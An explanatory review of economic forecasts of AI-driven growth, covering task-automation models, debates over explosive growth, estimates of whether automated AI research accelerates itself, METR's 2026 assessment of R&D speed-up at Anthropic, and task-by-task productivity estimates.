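GATE, a model that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, predicts much faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent. The researchers were surprised by such large effects so early.

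Epoch AI's setting for how easily tasks replace each other corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, the weak-links formula multiplies output by about 2.5 when 30 percent of tasks become free. Output would then grow 20 percent a year if the change took five years, and less than 5 percent a year if it took 20. Reaching 30 percent in five years would require AI to take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That is four times the rate Jones and Tonetti found for American business and just under twice the rate they found for the computer industry.

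The GATE result is less unusual than it sounds and is mostly a claim about pace. Nobody can estimate that pace from the history of slower technologies. AI companies' progress on software tasks since 2024 would be more informative, but it doesn't show how quickly hospitals and builders will adopt the companies' products.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In 2024, Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a task model to study how full automation would affect wages. The table shows output and wages in an example economy with 100 workers and 400 machines as the machines become able to do more tasks. In this example, σ = 0.5 and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do.

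| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 154 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 50% | 320 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 400 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 471 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 500 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first automation helps workers, because they concentrate on the tasks only they can do while machines do the rest. Past some point, there are more workers than those tasks need. When machines can do 80 percent of the tasks, the number of workers per human task equals the number of machines per automated task, and a worker is worth exactly as much as a machine. Automating more tasks then adds nothing to output until the economy has more machines.

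The turning point depends on the number of machines. With 900 machines instead of 400, workers would remain scarce until machines could do 90 percent of tasks. Wages hold up if the number of machines grows faster than the range of tasks they can do, and fall otherwise.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Tom Cunningham's collection of such forecasts, reports Korinek and Suh's simulations. If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. If this takes five years, output grows about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. The two growth rates are nearly the same because, once automation is complete, growth depends on how fast the economy can reinvest in machines, not on how long automation took.

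The 85 percent figure has much weaker support than the claim that wages might rise and then fall. Trammell and Korinek (the same Korinek) point out that economists can observe only the combined results of workers and machines, not how productive each is. Two versions of the equation can therefore fit today's wages and output equally well but give different wages after full automation, and no data available before then would show which is right.

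Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, describes a 25-fold gap between Korinek's 18 percent and Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 percent. But Acemoglu's figure is the total gain over ten years, so the gap per year is about 250-fold. Korinek also assumes that machines will be able to do everything, whereas Acemoglu assumes they will be able to do rather little.

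### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus searched ordinary economic statistics for signs that might appear if machines were about to take over production. Trammell and Korinek summarise his findings.

| Sign of an approaching takeoff | Why it would matter | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines replace workers easily (elasticity above 1) | Growth no longer waits for workers | Still below 1 |
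| Growth is speeding up | The takeoff would have started | Not rising |
| Computers and software make up a soaring share of capital | The inputs that replace people would be taking over investment | No surge |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Labour's share falls as machines replace people | Small rise, with other likely causes |

Trammell or Korinek has since repeated the analysis with data up to 2025, reached the same conclusions, and also found little sign of a takeoff in the supply chains for robots and computers. The American labour share has continued to fall, as it would in a takeoff, but it was already falling in the 1990s.

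These tests are good at detecting a slow takeoff driven by the accumulation of machines. But if AI first automates research inside a few companies and only then spreads to production, growth and labour's share could change with little warning. Negative results in 2025 are therefore decent evidence against a takeoff already under way, but weak evidence about 2035.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

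In 2023, before GATE, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, using the usual threshold of 30 percent a year. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it isn't justified. Their central argument combines Hanson's point about copyable workers with Kremer's point that more minds produce more ideas.

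In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu's opponent warned that the further people take a model from the setting it was built for, the less they should trust its simplifications. Besiroglu answered that growth had accelerated this much before, when people took up farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. He also noted that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones.

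The precedents support Besiroglu less than he suggests. Growth did rise about tenfold in the Industrial Revolution, but from such a low base that the increase was only about three percentage points. Countries that grew at 10 percent were copying technology that already existed elsewhere, which an economy at the frontier can't do. The case for 30 percent growth rests on the theory of copyable workers, since history shows only that growth rates aren't fixed.

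The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments but considers the method limited. That seems a little harsh on Erdil and Besiroglu, who did cover obstacles such as regulation and physical bottlenecks, although a review can list obstacles more easily than it can measure them.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

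Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). They hold this view while accepting that AI's abilities are exploding and that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce a growth explosion once machines replace labour.

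They ask readers to estimate how rich people will be and then work out the growth rate this implies. Someone who thinks people will be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich means 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes people 100 times as rich as today. This is a useful check on whether a forecaster has thought through the number, but it is poor evidence about AI because people's sense of how rich they could plausibly become was formed by a lifetime of 2 percent growth.

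Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. Automation happens fast and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption restates the weak-links argument in terms of spending. GDP statistics weight each good's growth by its share of spending. If half of all spending goes to things that machines can't make more of, output of everything else has to grow 30 percent for GDP to grow 15 percent. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Patel doubted that such work could remain a big part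 of the economy next to machines that build factories and do research. But machines' work for one another counts in GDP only when it ends up in a final product that people, firms or governments buy, including new machines. An economy that invests most of its output could therefore grow fast even if consumers wanted only services that need human performers, such as live ballet.

The third assumption is therefore crucial, and economists disagree about it. Trammell and Korinek show that falling savings would stop the acceleration only if people became drastically less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, see more danger in the transition. Workers' savings fund part of automation, and automation can shrink workers' incomes before the owners of machines save enough to fund the rest. Edhan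 and Hellman derive the condition for getting past this point but don't estimate whether real economies meet it.

Current evidence supports Moll and Imas most directly on the first assumption. Shenk cites US Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors had put AI to use as of May 2026.

The fifth assumption isn't necessary, though. In Trammell and Korinek's models, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, and Binder gets doubling times of a year or two without assuming any new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. Double-digit growth is therefore more likely than it would be if all five assumptions were required. The other four are also linked, since whatever persuades firms to automate quickly would probably persuade them to invest.

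The weak-links formula gives a rough idea of how far apart the two sides are. Suppose growth would be 2 percent a year without AI. To raise it to 4.7 percent for 15 years, AI would need to make about 18 percent of tasks free if σ is 0.5, or 24 percent if σ is 0.3. For 10 percent growth over the same period, the shares are 43 and 55 percent. So the two sides disagree, roughly, about whether AI and robots will do a fifth or half of the economy's work at almost no cost by 2041. All four shares assume that displaced workers find other jobs, and would have to be higher if some workers didn't.

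### The bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of an August 2026 bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it will, against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these 4-to-1 odds, the bet favours the fast-growth side only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

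Under the terms, growth counts from the highest level that output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession isn't enough to win. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

The bet covers a narrower claim than the essay. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032 or 20 percent in 2036, Moll would win the bet but the essay's forecast would be wrong. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which total output grows 15 percent in 2030, would fall just short of the bet's threshold that year, because the population is growing and output per person would therefore grow slightly less than total output.

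Measurement could also decide the bet. If prices collapsed as Binder expects, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could lose even if they were right about the factories.

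## Estimates of whether automated research speeds itself up

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires, among other things, explosive progress through automated research. Whether automated research would produce such progress depends largely on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists have measured this for crops, computer chips and whole economies, and since 2024 a few researchers have tried to measure it for AI software.

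### The returns parameter

Kremer's fuller equation, which gives technical progress from research effort and existing knowledge, is an idea-production function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of change of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

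The returns parameter, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the technology four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the technology takes four times the cumulative effort.

Better technology directly increases the number of software researchers, but it does little to increase the number of human researchers, apart from the old population feedback. Let *A* be the amount of research that one chip can do per day. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers run on a fixed set of chips and take a year to double *A*, so that 2,000 can now run on the same chips. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, and the larger team finishes it in eight and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, and the larger team needs two years.

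| *r* | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that nobody adds any chips. Even in the 0.8 row, technology improves a thousandfold in 25 years, so a forecaster who expects the loop to fade can still expect a lot of progress. (Ord uses the letter *r* for something else, the combined exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point, where λ equals β.)

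Loops of this kind already exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. But people still did much of the design work, so the number of researchers didn't double each time the chips did.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). They divided spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divided each field's growth rate by that number and called the result research productivity.

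| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | 5.1% |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield per acre | about 5%, with large differences between crops |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | New kinds of molecule approved | 3.5% |

In the most famous case, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35 percent a year, but by the end of the period studied, sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

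These findings don't rule out research that speeds itself up. Research productivity falls whenever β is above zero, which is true in every row of the table above, including the ones where progress accelerates. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast research productivity falls compared with how fast the technology improves. For chips, 35 divided by 6.8 gives an *r* of about 5, meaning that about four doublings of research effort produced more than twenty doublings of transistors. For the whole economy, productivity growth of roughly 1.6 percent a year divided by 5.1 gives an *r* of about 0.3.

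With the study's figure for chips, the feedback loop would speed up, but with its figure for the whole economy, the loop would die out. A forecaster using Bloom and colleagues' evidence has to decide which of the two AI software resembles more. The chip figure probably makes research look more productive than it is, because it leaves out most of the cost of building ever more expensive factories. The figure for the economy probably makes research look less productive than it is, because productivity statistics miss many improvements in the quality of goods. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap between the two figures, which is more than tenfold.

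### Returns to AI software

For software, the numerator of the ratio is reasonably well estimated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles about one and a half times a year.

The bottom half, the growth of research effort, is much harder to measure. In a 2024 survey of methods, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked for fields of software with usable records. The best was the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteers log their tests of proposed changes, and it gave an *r* of about 0.8. Several other fields gave values above 1, but those estimates relied on cruder counts of people or papers and had wide margins of error. The result from the field with the best data counts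 slightly against the optimists, but it may not apply more broadly, because chess programs are small and chess is a single task on which the software was already far better than any person.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used this evidence to make a forecast for Forethought. They assumed that *r* for AI software was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and that it would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. The forecast is conditional on AI already being able to do all of the research. The range for *r* also depends on a judgement about which evidence to trust, so the 60 percent is mostly that judgement expressed as a probability.

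The worst problem is that AI companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time. Suppose efficiency doubles one and a half times a year while the number of researchers doubles once. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.5. But if the computing power available for experiments doubles twice a year, and it matters as much as researchers do, then research effort grows by one and a half doublings a year and *r* is 1.

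The mistake then makes the forecast less accurate in a second way. Once software does the research on a fixed set of chips, the number of researchers grows but the computing available for experiments doesn't. If researchers and computing contribute equally to research, the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Better algorithms may reduce this problem by letting the same chips run more experiments. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but much less if they have to test ideas at the scale of the largest ones.

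In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. One version of their equation found that they replaced each other easily, but another, which allowed for experiments having to grow with the size of the leading models, found that they hardly did so at all. The data weren't enough to show which version was right, and nobody outside the companies knew at the time.

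Estimates also depend on what counts as an improvement. Treating better software as equivalent to more researchers implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The condition for an explosion then has two parts, each a ratio of an observable growth rate to the growth rate of research inputs. Both ratios can in principle be measured, but each requires good data on inputs.

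### Several fields at once, and weak links

AI researchers depend on other technologies besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

A network of fields can accelerate even if progress in each field would fade on its own. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and their number grows when either improves. Progress then accelerates if the two fields' returns parameters add up to more than 1. Software progress with an *r* of 0.8 would fade by itself, but it would accelerate when combined with chip progress with an *r* of just 0.4, and Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips is far higher than that. The network would still move at the speed of its slower parts for much of the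 time, because making better chips requires building factories.

The results of a model like this are only as reliable as the estimates of returns that go into it, and for software those are the weak estimates above. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research away from a balanced growth path among the things left to measure. On a balanced growth path, inputs and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, and dividing one growth rate by the other gives *r* only under that condition. AI companies in 2026 are far from such a path. The paper also does not estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic growth feeds back into research.

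In Jones and Tonetti's model, whose projections of slow acceleration appeared in the previous section, machines can also take over research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts this model with the network model. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links hold back idea production just as they hold back output. In the network model, a singularity (growth that approaches infinity by a definite date) is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

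In the weak-links formula, if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples total research effort, as long as the researchers move to the remaining tasks. If that share falls 4.2 percent a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti found for the computer industry, halving it takes 16 years and research effort grows about 9 percent a year. If AI took over half of the remaining research tasks every year, effort would quadruple annually. The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest, and they differ most in an input, the pace of automation.

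Both approaches could still overestimate what AI researchers would contribute. If copies of one system mostly have the same ideas, λ is lower for them than for people. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Paper counts are a weak measure of progress, so the extra papers may not make up for the narrower range. In their own model, AI at first leads firms to try more radical combinations of ideas, but past a certain level of automation, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that firms go back to safer, smaller improvements.

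### How long one round takes

An AI company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord's paper examines this delay, which the equation above leaves out because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each new idea took effect immediately. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. The paper contains no estimates or calibration.

If every generation takes three months, there are four a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generations get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a limited period. Ord takes a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that doubles their own speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer's equation gives the same pattern for population.

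Nobody expects real technology to keep speeding up forever, and a limit would change the figures in the earlier table. In the row where *r* is 2, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. If each doubling needs a new training run, and no run can take less than three months, growth in that row stops speeding up at the fifth doubling and stays at sixteenfold a year. Ord thinks some minimum doubling time is likely, and expects an explosion to have rising growth rates at first, then very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

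Ord also distinguishes growth that speeds up from growth that reaches infinity on a particular date, which economists' equations tend to merge. If the growth rate of some measure rises from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30, growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity on any date if the pattern continues. In a simple power law like the one above, growth that speeds up always reaches infinity on some date, but Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. Measuring *r* over a few years therefore can't prove that an explosion has begun or rule one out, because the answer depends on how the relation behaves much further along. He would still take a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

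None of this makes fast progress unlikely or safe. If automation made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even without an explosion in any mathematical sense.

### Inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, every public estimate relied on guesses about what AI companies put into their research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

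The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

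METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent, and said other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. The result surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

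Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that researchers must become roughly ten times as productive, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

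The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to be poor judges of their own speed-up and Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't settle whether researchers and experiments count equally, as the calculation assumes. If researchers counted for 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give 10 to 39 times before any allowance for harder ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though colleagues at METR disagree.

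### What a doubled pace says about *r*

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into stages and asks how much extra research labour a more capable model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing is limited, and how much the extra effort improves capability.

He now thinks better models increase labour much more than he had thought, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index produced an enormous increase in labour. He has changed his view on limited computing only slightly. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra researchers are useless without extra chips, but it doesn't test the milder view that computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He is a bit more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of effort produces,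 because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Overall, he considers an accelerating loop more likely than before but says the evidence "could still go either way".

Simple arithmetic supports that caution. Suppose the arrival of capable AI researchers immediately cuts the time for a doubling from 12 months to six, and the loop then runs by itself. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 5.3 months. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 7.1 months. Progress keeps accelerating in the first case and slows down in the second, but after two doublings the two cases are less than two months apart, at 11.3 and 13.1 months. An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace is too imprecise to distinguish them.

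The gains at Anthropic also came while AI was taking over more of the work. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, and little from AI working entirely on its own. Raising AI's share of tasks from a tenth to half can increase research effort a great deal, but the share can't exceed 100 percent. Once AI does all the tasks, research labour grows only as fast as software and chips improve, which is the situation *r* describes. An explosive loop and a fading one would both produce a strong effect while AI is taking over tasks.

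*r* is measured in doublings of research ability per chip, while the index is based on benchmark scores, and a given rise in the index needn't mean the same gain in research ability at every level. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale but exponentially if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work such as deciding which experiments are worth running. But METR also had signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had at times understated real-world effects.

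### What the redactions remove

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public version contains METR's main conclusions in full, but only outlines or omits the reasons for some of them.

METR saw Anthropic's history of algorithmic efficiency, its headcount, its training compute in many areas and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. Estimating the returns parameter, *r*, requires these data for both halves of the ratio. Outsiders have only a benchmark index and a few sentences about inputs. They can check roughly that progress sped up, but they can't calculate *r*, separate the effect of researchers from that of computing, or test the guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the gain.

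METR saw no evidence of limits in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The analysis of particular bottlenecks is among the redacted material, so readers have only METR's tentative summary of the most relevant evidence yet on whether compute holds back automated research.

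Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. The second reason has some merit. The more an AI company learns about how quickly research speeds itself up, the more dangerous its findings are to publish, so the best estimates of *r* may stay inside the companies, where forecasters can't use them. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, a smaller disclosure that might be easier to get.

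## Task-by-task estimates of AI's effect on output

However fast AI companies improve their models, everyone else gains only by using them for particular tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. Two 2024 papers estimate this gain by adding up the savings on each task. They use the same formula, but one estimate is ten times the other. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. These scenarios use nearly the same formula, and their productivity gains differ about twentyfold.

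### Adding up small savings

Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a year and spends $3 billion of that on bookkeeping. If bookkeeping becomes 10 percent cheaper, the country can make everything it made before and free $300 million worth of people and equipment for other work. Output rises by about 0.3 percent, which is bookkeeping's 3 percent share of output times the 10 percent saving. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this calculation works in any efficient, competitive economy, as long as the savings are small.

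Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, uses Hulten's theorem to estimate what AI will add to TFP over ten years. He multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of cost

The exposed share is the part of output that comes from tasks AI could speed up. The profitable share is the part of those tasks where firms would find AI worth paying for. Multiplying the last two numbers, the labour saved and labour's share of the task's cost, gives the cost saving. If AI saves a quarter of the labour in a task, and labour is half of what the task costs, the task becomes an eighth cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that free software would add 2 percent to output comes from the same arithmetic, with a cost saving of 100 percent.

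This formula covers only tasks that people already do and pay for, so it leaves out new products, faster research and anything users get for free. The value users get for free is already fairly large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is about half a percent of American GDP, not far below the whole measured gain Acemoglu expects after ten years.

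### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu sets the exposed share at 19.9 percent, the profitable share at 23 percent, the labour saving at 27 percent and labour's share of cost at 53.5 percent. The first two imply that firms will use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's work. The last two imply that this work will become 14.4 percent cheaper. Multiplied together, they give a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. Even between 1973 and 1990, the slow stretch in Jones's data, American TFP grew 0.8 points a year. (Setting labour's share of cost at 57 percent instead gives 0.70, which probably explains the 0.71 percent that Shenk quotes.)

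The 19.9 percent comes from 2023 research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks language models could make significantly faster. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites a similar study that found 18.5 percent in rich countries. So the figure looks sound as a measure of what 2023 language models could help with.

The 23 percent figure is much weaker. It comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. They found that at current costs American firms would profit from using it for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. But a factory that wants cameras to spot faulty parts usually has to pay for a system trained on its own parts, and a small factory may never earn that money back. A language model can do many tasks without such custom training, so more of its uses should be worth the cost. The figure also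 has to hold for ten years, even though computing gets cheaper every year.

Varying labour's share of cost between 50 and 60 percent changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with different inputs. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, based on the comparison in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs.

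| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP gain over ten years after this change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The change to the exposed share accounts for the largest part of the gap and has the least evidence behind it. The 60 percent figure comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that occupations require rather than at individual tasks. Teachers, for example, rely heavily on reading, writing and explaining, which AI does well, but they spend much of their day on tasks that a chatbot couldn't do. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study doesn't give a share of GDP and assume that the GDP share would be similar.

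Aghion and Bunel's change to the profitable share is much easier to defend. Svanberg and colleagues had also estimated how the 23 percent would rise as costs fell. Aghion and Bunel cite research showing that the cost of computing had been falling 22 percent a year, and at that rate about half the vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs fell 50 percent a year, the share would reach 80 percent. Replacing the 23 percent share with 50 percent in Acemoglu's calculation, and changing nothing else, gives a gain of 1.4 percent.

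Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest inputs they consider plausible, and then the highest. They leave out any effect of AI on research, which would raise the estimates, and any effect of a few companies controlling data and computing power, which they think could lower them.

They also make a separate estimate based on two earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, once factories had rearranged their machines around small electric motors. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year between 1996 and 2007, as computers and the internet spread. If AI raises productivity growth over the next decade as much as electric motors did, it will add 1.3 points a year. If it raises growth as much as computers and the internet did, it will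 add 0.8 points.

This method depends on picking two successful technologies and on the starting date. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became the main approach to AI, to argue that the gains are due about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

### The studies behind the savings

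Both labour savings come from averaging a few studies, all published in 2023.

| Researchers | Tool | People | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Assistant that suggests replies, built on a language model older than ChatGPT | About 5,000 customer-service agents at one firm | Solving customers' problems by online chat | 14% more problems solved per hour |
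| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT | About 450 professionals with degrees | Short pieces of writing, such as press releases | 40% less time |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, which suggests code | 95 programmers | Writing one small web server | 56% less time |

Acemoglu averages 14 and 40 percent to get 27 percent. He leaves out the programming study because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include that study's 56 percent. They also replace the 14 percent with 25, because the agents kept improving and solved about 25 percent more problems after three months with the tool. The average of 25, 40 and 56 percent is about 40 percent.

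These averages mix gains in output per hour with savings in time per task. The two measures differ, since solving 14 percent more problems per hour means spending 12 percent less time on each. Converting everything to time saved lowers each average by only a point or two, so the mistake matters little here, but it becomes serious when the gains are large.

Acemoglu uses these results for a forecast that runs to 2034, so he assumes that AI will save no more labour then than the tools of the early 2020s did. That has already turned out to be too pessimistic. He also assumes that writing a press release or answering a customer's question resembles the average exposed task. That may be too optimistic, because researchers choose tasks that people can finish in an hour and that others can easily grade, and AI does best on those. Acemoglu himself expects smaller savings on tasks where success depends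 on context and is hard to measure, and he lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent to allow for that.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) drops the first assumption. Using experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, it projects that people using AI will on average get 175 percent more done per hour over the coming decade. Multiplying this by the exposed share of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives a TFP gain of about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

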